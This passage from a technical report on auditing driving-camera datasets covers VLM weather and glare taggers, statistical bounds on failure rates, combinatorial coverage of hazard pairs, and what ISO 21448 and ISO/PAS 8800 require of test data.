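| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The other two models recognised only 4 and 5 percent of the light fog at night. Yoo and colleagues give no human score for the same frames, so the fog may be invisible in many of them. Either way, error rates from one kind of fog don't apply to another. An auditor who used the 96 percent rate measured on dense daytime fog to correct for light fog at night would underestimate its prevalence about tenfold, even without false alarms.

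Some of the errors on clear frames are disagreements about what "snow" means. Qwen3-VL-8B mislabelled 104 of the 200 clear frames, 53 of them as snow. In 47 of those 53, it also described the road as snow-covered, so it probably took "snow" to include snow on the ground. Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with BDD100K in *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*. They call a scene snowy only if snow is falling, while BDD100K's annotators do so if there is snow on the ground. An auditor can avoid this by asking separately about what is in the air and what is on the road.

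Another test suggests that rain is harder to recognise than snow. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled every snowy highway scene correctly and over 90 percent of the clear ones, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear ones when there was little visible sign of rain.

Rivera and colleagues also tested several models on 257 scenes they had recorded in Germany and labelled by hand. The best weather tagger had an accuracy of 76.7 percent but a macro F1 of only 37.5 percent. As with the variations classifier, good results on common conditions hide failures on rare ones. Some difficult labels had fewer than ten examples. In one rainy scene with snow on the ground, most models tagged the weather as "snowy" and missed the water drops on the lens.

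### Prompts and false alarms

How a model is prompted can matter as much as which model is used. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 road and weather conditions. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. GPT-4o named the right condition for 40 percent of the images when it chose from one long list. It named the right condition for 73 percent when five separate prompts each covered one subject, such as weather or signs, and told it how to reason step by step. The longer prompts used about 18 times as much text per image.

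With this method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick recognised between 69 and 77 percent of the weather images, while the smaller Molmo-72B recognised 32 percent. The first three may do worse on other datasets, because Ünal and colleagues chose the prompt using the same images, most of which show daytime scenes.

The test also doesn't count false alarms. Each image has only one label, so a model that named all 232 conditions every time would get a perfect score. The researchers counted false alarms in a separate test on Mapillary Vistas, for fixed elements such as signs and road markings. In that test, 18 percent of GPT-4o's detections and 29 percent of Gemini's were wrong. The researchers consider 73 percent too low for onboard monitoring of driving conditions, but good enough for offline audits in which people check the results.

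### Glare and faults at the camera

The best result for glare on real images comes from Rivera's 257 scenes, which people had labeled by whether brightness impaired the view. The best model agreed with the human label in 88.7 percent of scenes, with a macro F1 score of 81.6 percent. Some of its errors were false alarms on bright images in which important details were still visible. Because it was the best of several models on a small test set, it may do less well on other images. It took 4.8 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, about as long as the person in the example at the start of this section. A faster model in the same test took 0.4 seconds.

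Tests on camera faults have mostly used simulated damage. In Xie, Kong and colleagues' *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), twelve models answered multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with an image.

| Simulated problem | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Water or an obstacle on the lens | 29.3% | 50.8% |
| Sensor faults | 44.3% | 52.3% |
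| Motion and zoom blur | 34.3% | 79.8% |
| Transmission errors | 36.8% | 44.8% |

The best model differs from row to row. LLaVA-1.5-13B recognised blur best but got only 15.5 percent on lens problems. Some of the sensor questions also asked how many cameras had failed, which is a different task from recognising a fault in a single image. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Xie and colleagues also found that models rarely mention a damaged image unless someone asks about it. On multiple-choice questions about the movement of objects, GPT-4o was right 59.0 percent of the time with the normal images and 59.5 percent with completely black ones. A model can therefore give plausible answers based on the wording of the question and general knowledge about traffic. An auditor can test for this by including some black frames and checking whether the tagger still tags them as sunny.

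A model's confidence may also be least useful where a hazard is present. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added artificial glare to images and asked five models questions about the traffic. On one set of questions, glare reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 44.5 to 37.2 percent. It also reduced the probability that a correct answer had a higher certainty score than a wrong one from 65 to 52 percent, which is close to chance. The questions weren't about hazards, so this is only indirect evidence about taggers, but it is a reason to check some low-confidence frames too.

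Specially trained networks are an alternative for detecting dirt on the lens. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that networks that outline the dirt pixel by pixel do better than ones that classify square tiles of the image. It also reports imprecise outlines in the WoodScape labels, so a network that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce their errors.

### Hazards without a tested tagger

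The next table shows which hazards these studies tested separately.

| Hazard | Trained classifier, real images | Vision-language model, real images | Vision-language model, simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | only with other particles | yes | yes |
| Rain | only with other particles | yes | yes |
| Darkness or night | yes | yes | yes |
| Glare or overexposure | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion by other objects | yes | no | no |
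| Blur | yes | no | yes |
| Dirty lens or windscreen | yes | no | yes |
| Strong lens distortion | no | no | no |
| Sensor faults | no | no | yes |
| Reflections of the street | no | no | no |

The distortion classifier doesn't count as a test for strong distortion, because its test frames included no severe cases. The 42 "trigger conditions" in Ünal's dataset may include some of the hazards marked "no", but the paper gives one score for the whole group.

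A limited literature search found no tested tagger for shop windows, wet roads or other surfaces that mirror the street, though one may exist. Until someone tests one on hand-labelled examples, auditors have to look for these reflections by eye.

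## Sample size, combinations and what safety standards ask for

In the stereo audits, one acceptable image was enough to count a hazard as covered. But one passed test is very weak evidence that a system copes well with a hazard, since a system that fails on 95 percent of foggy images still has a 5 percent chance of passing one. After 96 independent passes, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3 percent. Hazards also occur together, so a test set needs combinations such as fog at night. In studies of driving and railway datasets, 83 to 99.7 percent of the pairs of conditions checked for were present, but most of those conditions were objects, not hazards. Safety standards call for complete and representative test data, but critics find little practical guidance in them on how to collect it.

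### Images needed to rule out a high failure rate

A tester first decides what counts as a pass, for example that the algorithm finds every pedestrian within 50 metres. Let $p$ be the share of all images with the hazard on which the algorithm fails. The probability that $k$ independent images all pass is then $(1-p)^k$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is down to 5 percent. Setting $(1-p)^k = 0.05$ gives

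$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Images, all passed | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The WildDash 2 benchmark has about twelve images with severe particles. For larger samples of $k$ images with no failures, the bound is close to $3/k$, so halving it takes twice as many images. A single failure among the 96 images would raise the bound from 3.1 to just under 5 percent.

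The formula assumes that the images are a random sample of the hazard as the system will encounter it, so it doesn't apply when an auditor picks the strongest example of each hazard. A pass on such an image is more encouraging than a pass on an average one, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

For ten hazards at once, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula. A bound of 3.1 percent then requires 170 images per hazard instead of 96.

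### Why frames from one video count for less

At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than half a metre between frames. The street, the camera, the fog and the smear on the windscreen stay almost the same. If the algorithm passes on one frame, it will very probably pass on the next, so testing the second frame adds little information.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If $n$ frames come from videos with $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video, the frames are worth about

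$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Suppose 96 frames come from 12 videos with eight frames each, and the correlation is 0.9. They are worth about 13 images, and the upper bound is about 20 percent instead of 3. Separate videos may not be fully independent either, if the same car recorded them on the same foggy morning.

Requiring only a minimum number of frames doesn't address this problem. One example of a proper requirement in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* is that the real-world test dataset shall include at least 2,200 frames. A camera at 30 frames per second records that many in about 73 seconds. A minimum number of separate drives or places would be a better requirement.

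### Pairs and triples of hazards

An algorithm may handle fog and darkness separately but fail when they occur together. To argue for testing combinations, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) compares a detector's outputs for four combinations of vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers in an otherwise unchanged scene. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that accidents often involve several conditions at once, and cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

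Software testers use a measure called combinatorial coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the proportion of valid combinations of $t$ settings that appear in a dataset. Testers first have to divide continuous quantities such as fog density into steps. WildDash's severity labels already provide such steps, with three settings for each of ten risk clusters.

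The ten clusters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of settings, such as severe blur with no windscreen problem, which makes 405 combinations. The clusters also form 120 groups of three, each with 27 combinations, which makes 3,240. Covering every combination of all ten clusters would take 59,049 images.

Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer images, because each image has a setting for every cluster and so covers 45 pairs and 120 triples at once. Covering all 405 pairs takes at least 405/45 = 9 images, and covering all 3,240 triples takes at least 3,240/120 = 27.

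With ten clusters, nine images are too few to cover every pair of settings, and 27 are too few to cover every triple. Nine images would have to show each pair exactly once, so each setting of a cluster would appear in three of them. Any one image would then share its setting in each cluster with two others, which makes 20 matches over the ten clusters. But it can share at most one setting with each of the other eight images, or some pair would appear twice, so it can have at most eight matches. The 27 images fail for the same reason, because nine of them would have no blur, and those nine would have to show every pair of settings of the remaining clusters exactly once.

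A test set that covers every pair may contain only one image of each. Requiring 96 images of each pair, as in the table of bounds, raises the lower bound on the set's size from 9 images to 864.

Testing pairs may not be enough. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) reports that, in studies of real examples, combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90 percent of software failures. The paper notes that a fault may still depend on more conditions than the tester combined. The 90 percent figure comes from ordinary software and may not hold for neural networks.

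### Combinations that cannot occur or are too rare

Some combinations are impossible, and a tester should remove them from the total. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Similarly, the sun can't blind a camera at night, but headlamps can, so severe overexposure and severe underexposure can occur in the same image. Because WildDash's clusters merge several causes, few of the 405 pairs are impossible in general.

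More pairs are impossible for a particular car, because a fixed camera always shows the same amount of the bonnet and has the same lens distortion. With those two clusters fixed, a carmaker has 301 pairs to cover instead of 405.

Rare combinations are harder to deal with. In WildDash 2, 0.1 percent of frames have severe distortion and 0.5 percent have severe variations. If the two were independent, about one frame in 200,000 would have both. By the same calculation, about 20 of the 45 pairs of severe hazards have an expected count below one in the 632 positive benchmark images. Ordinary footage would contain even fewer of these combinations, since Zendel's team searched for difficult scenes.

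A tester shouldn't remove a rare pair from the total just because it is difficult to photograph, since that would hide the gap. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) suggest filtering the images that a coverage tool proposes, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain. Rare images can also be made artificially. Kacker and Kuhn (2021) apply combinations of basic image transformations to an existing driving image, and Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose closing coverage gaps with synthetic images. However, an algorithm's result on artificial fog may not hold for real fog.

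### Coverage measured on vision datasets

In 2020, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues measured pair coverage in two driving datasets, Cityscapes and A2D2, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They found no sufficiently detailed records of conditions, so they used the segmentation classes instead. A class, such as car or tunnel, counted as present in an image if it covered at least about 50 pixels, and otherwise as absent. Sahu and Carlan used labels for objects and weather to measure pair coverage in RailSem19, which contains 8,500 images taken from trains and trams.

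| Study | Dataset | Pairs to cover | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladisch and colleagues | Cityscapes, 2,307 training images | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Gladisch and colleagues | Cityscapes, 464 validation images | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| Gladisch and colleagues | A2D2, 10,557 images | 2,812 | 96.4% |
| Sahu and Carlan | RailSem19 | 714 | 99.7% |

Most of the missing pairs in the Cityscapes training images result from the choice of attributes rather than from anything missing from the streets. Three of the 34 attributes have the same value in every image. For example, the recording car is always in the picture, and no image has a labelled licence plate. These three attributes account for 195 of about 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98 percent.

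In A2D2, "rain dirt" is among the three classes with the most missing combinations, and the only one of them that is clearly a visual hazard. The other figures give almost no information about hazards, because a dataset can cover every pairwise combination of cars, tunnels and traffic signs and still have no images of glare.

RailSem19 covers 712 of 714 pairs, but that figure is misleading. The weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the missing fog didn't count as a gap. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to the test images, their network's mIoU fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. They had selected the labels by hand. They recommend including all labels relevant to the domain, and a hazard checklist could supply them.

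Gladisch and colleagues also compared designed tests with random ones, using a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. The scene's ten attributes, which included time of day, fog, rain and reflections on the road, had 321 possible pairs of values. Software designed 21 tests that covered every pair. Twenty-one random tests missed 28.5 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two. The random tests came from the model of the scene. On real roads, fog is much rarer than clear air, so covering the same pairs by driving around without a plan would probably take far more images.

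Coverage can also help compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) propose measuring the difference in combinations between datasets to predict how well a trained model will perform. For instance, if the test images include foggy nights but the training images don't, the tester has reason to expect more errors on those images. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that how useful such measures are depends heavily on the dataset.

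Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination occurs in training data, rather than only whether it is present. They found that an uneven distribution could raise or lower performance, and that adding data might not remove its effects. Their pilot study used one dataset and classical algorithms, so it is weak evidence about neural networks for images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a way to tag Cityscapes, BDD100K and RailSem19 automatically and search for combinations on which a network performs poorly. The method allows for tagging errors, which matters because a pair is counted correctly only if both hazards are tagged correctly.

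For questions about images, *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out that what pairwise coverage tests depends on how the tester divides the conditions into factors. If "light fog" and "dense fog" are two settings of one factor, both must be tested with every setting of a second factor, such as wording. If the kind of image damage and its strength are separate factors, fewer tests are enough, but a particular wording may never be tested with, for example, dense fog. The paper judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes rather than by coverage alone. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) find that existing testing frameworks still can't systematically explore robustness across combinations.

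### Equal weights or weights for exposure and harm

Weighted hazard coverage needs a weight for each hazard. One way to set the weight is to multiply the hazard's exposure (how often the system will encounter it) by the harm if the system fails.

Suppose a car drives in fog for 20 of every 1,000 hours and with a cracked lens for 0.1, but an hour with a cracked lens is 50 times as likely to end in a crash as an hour in fog. Multiplying exposure by relative crash risk gives weights of 20 × 1 = 20 for fog and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the cracked lens. A dataset that includes fog but no cracked lens has 50 percent coverage if the two hazards are weighted equally and 80 percent with these weights. If the tester weighted by exposure alone, coverage would be 99.5 percent, and the missing cracked lens would barely affect the result.

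The argument for weighting hazards is that testing time is limited. A carmaker that gives concave mirrors as much testing time as fog wastes some of it. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one method that ranks the key factors before generating tests for lane detection.

Equal weights are defensible because better weights are hard to know. Hazard datasets can't be used to estimate exposure, because their makers searched for difficult images. Measured impact scores aren't a stable guide to harm either, since the ranking of hazards on WildDash changed so much between 2018 and 2022. A developer could also choose weights that make its own dataset look good. With equal weights, other people can at least check the count, and rare hazards stay on the list.

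Cheng and colleagues offer a way to use both. They give each setting a whole-number weight and multiply the weights to find how many images a combination needs. If fog has a weight of 3 and night a weight of 2, the dataset needs six images of fog at night. Let $n_c$ be the number of images with combination $c$ and $w_c$ the number required. Coverage is then

$$C = \frac{\sum_c \min(n_c, w_c)}{\sum_c w_c},$$

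where the sums run over all possible combinations of the chosen size. A dataset with two images of fog at night gets 2 of the 6 points, and a dataset with 100 gets no more than 6. If every weight is at least 1, no hazard drops out. It seems sensible to use equal weights to decide whether a hazard needs a test at all, and unequal ones to decide how many images it needs.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method, with all weights set to 1, on a program that detects the car in front. They started with five simulated images and six attributes, such as weather and number of lanes. Their tool added six images to cover every possible pair of attribute values. The tool therefore works on a small problem, but the paper doesn't report whether the extra images revealed any failures.

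### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

According to Sahu and Carlan, ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, requires training, validation and test datasets to approximate the real world well. They criticise current standards and guidelines for giving no practical guidance on collecting such datasets.

A test set that mirrors real-world driving may contain too few images of rare hazards to test for them. If fog makes up 1 percent of driving, 10,000 random images will include about 100 with fog. If a sensor fault occurs in one image in a million, the same 10,000 images will almost certainly include none. A carmaker therefore needs a representative set to estimate the overall error rate and a second set with enough images of each hazard.

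ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, is more detailed about data. As *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes it, developers write requirements for a dataset, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. Verification checks that the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. The specification also names properties that a dataset should have. Three of them matter most for a hazard audit:

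- Completeness means that the data cover the defined range of inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night.
- Representativeness is a separate property, so a developer can't use a realistic mix of images as an excuse for missing hazards.
- Independence means that information doesn't leak between datasets, for example when consecutive frames of a video end up in both the training and test sets. Such a leak makes the score too high. Near-copies within the test set are a different problem, because they make the tester too confident in the score.

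ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. HAZOP, the method behind the hazard checklist, is one of four methods the paper discusses for this analysis. A hazard audit would work well as a completeness check within it.

The paper doesn't mention a minimum number of images per hazard in the specification, which leaves developers with a lot to work out. In one of its examples, a dataset must have at least 10,000 annotated images, and the proposed tests check that a dataset with 10,000 passes and one with 9,999 fails. These tests can't show whether 10,000 is the right number or whether any of the images contain fog.

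Sahu and Carlan propose a four-step process to fill the gap they criticise:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs, and identify the kind of weakness it can reveal.
2. Measure the dataset, and collect new images if it misses the target.
3. Run the algorithm on the new images and see whether its score falls. A fall means that the images have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat the process with another measure.

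In the trial with traffic signs, synthetic snow raised the share of missed stop signs from 3.33 to 32.6 percent. The process found a serious weakness, but because the new images were artificial, the trial didn't test the difficult part, collecting real ones. Keeping only images that lower the score also ties the test set to one version of an algorithm. The failure rate on such images is a poor estimate of the failure rate on the road, and the bounds in the first table no longer apply.

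Gladisch and colleagues' method is more directly useful for collecting images, because each designed test can serve as an instruction to the people recording them. Hazards are also easy to add later. When Gladisch and colleagues added road friction to a model with 15 other attributes, they needed at most 63 tests beyond the existing 420, and usually none if friction already varied at random.

### What coverage adds to a safety argument

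A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence for each claim. Sahu and Carlan's example uses coverage of conditions as evidence that the test data are adequate. It also includes tests with added noise, a measure of activity inside the network and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving.

In such an argument, coverage supports the claim that the team has at least one test for each hazard on its list. The team still has to justify the list, show that the algorithm passed the tests and have enough independent images. It can then multiply the upper bound on the failure rate for each hazard by the share of driving images that contain that hazard. If 1 percent of driving images contain fog and the algorithm passed on 96 independent foggy images, fog should cause failures in at most about 3 of every 10,000 driving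 images. If the algorithm had passed on only one foggy image, the limit would be 95 in 10,000.

A coverage gap can also be useful evidence. A carmaker with no test images of dense fog can't claim that its system works there, but it can exclude dense fog from the approved conditions. It then needs a different set of foggy images to test whether the system recognises the fog and hands control back to the driver.
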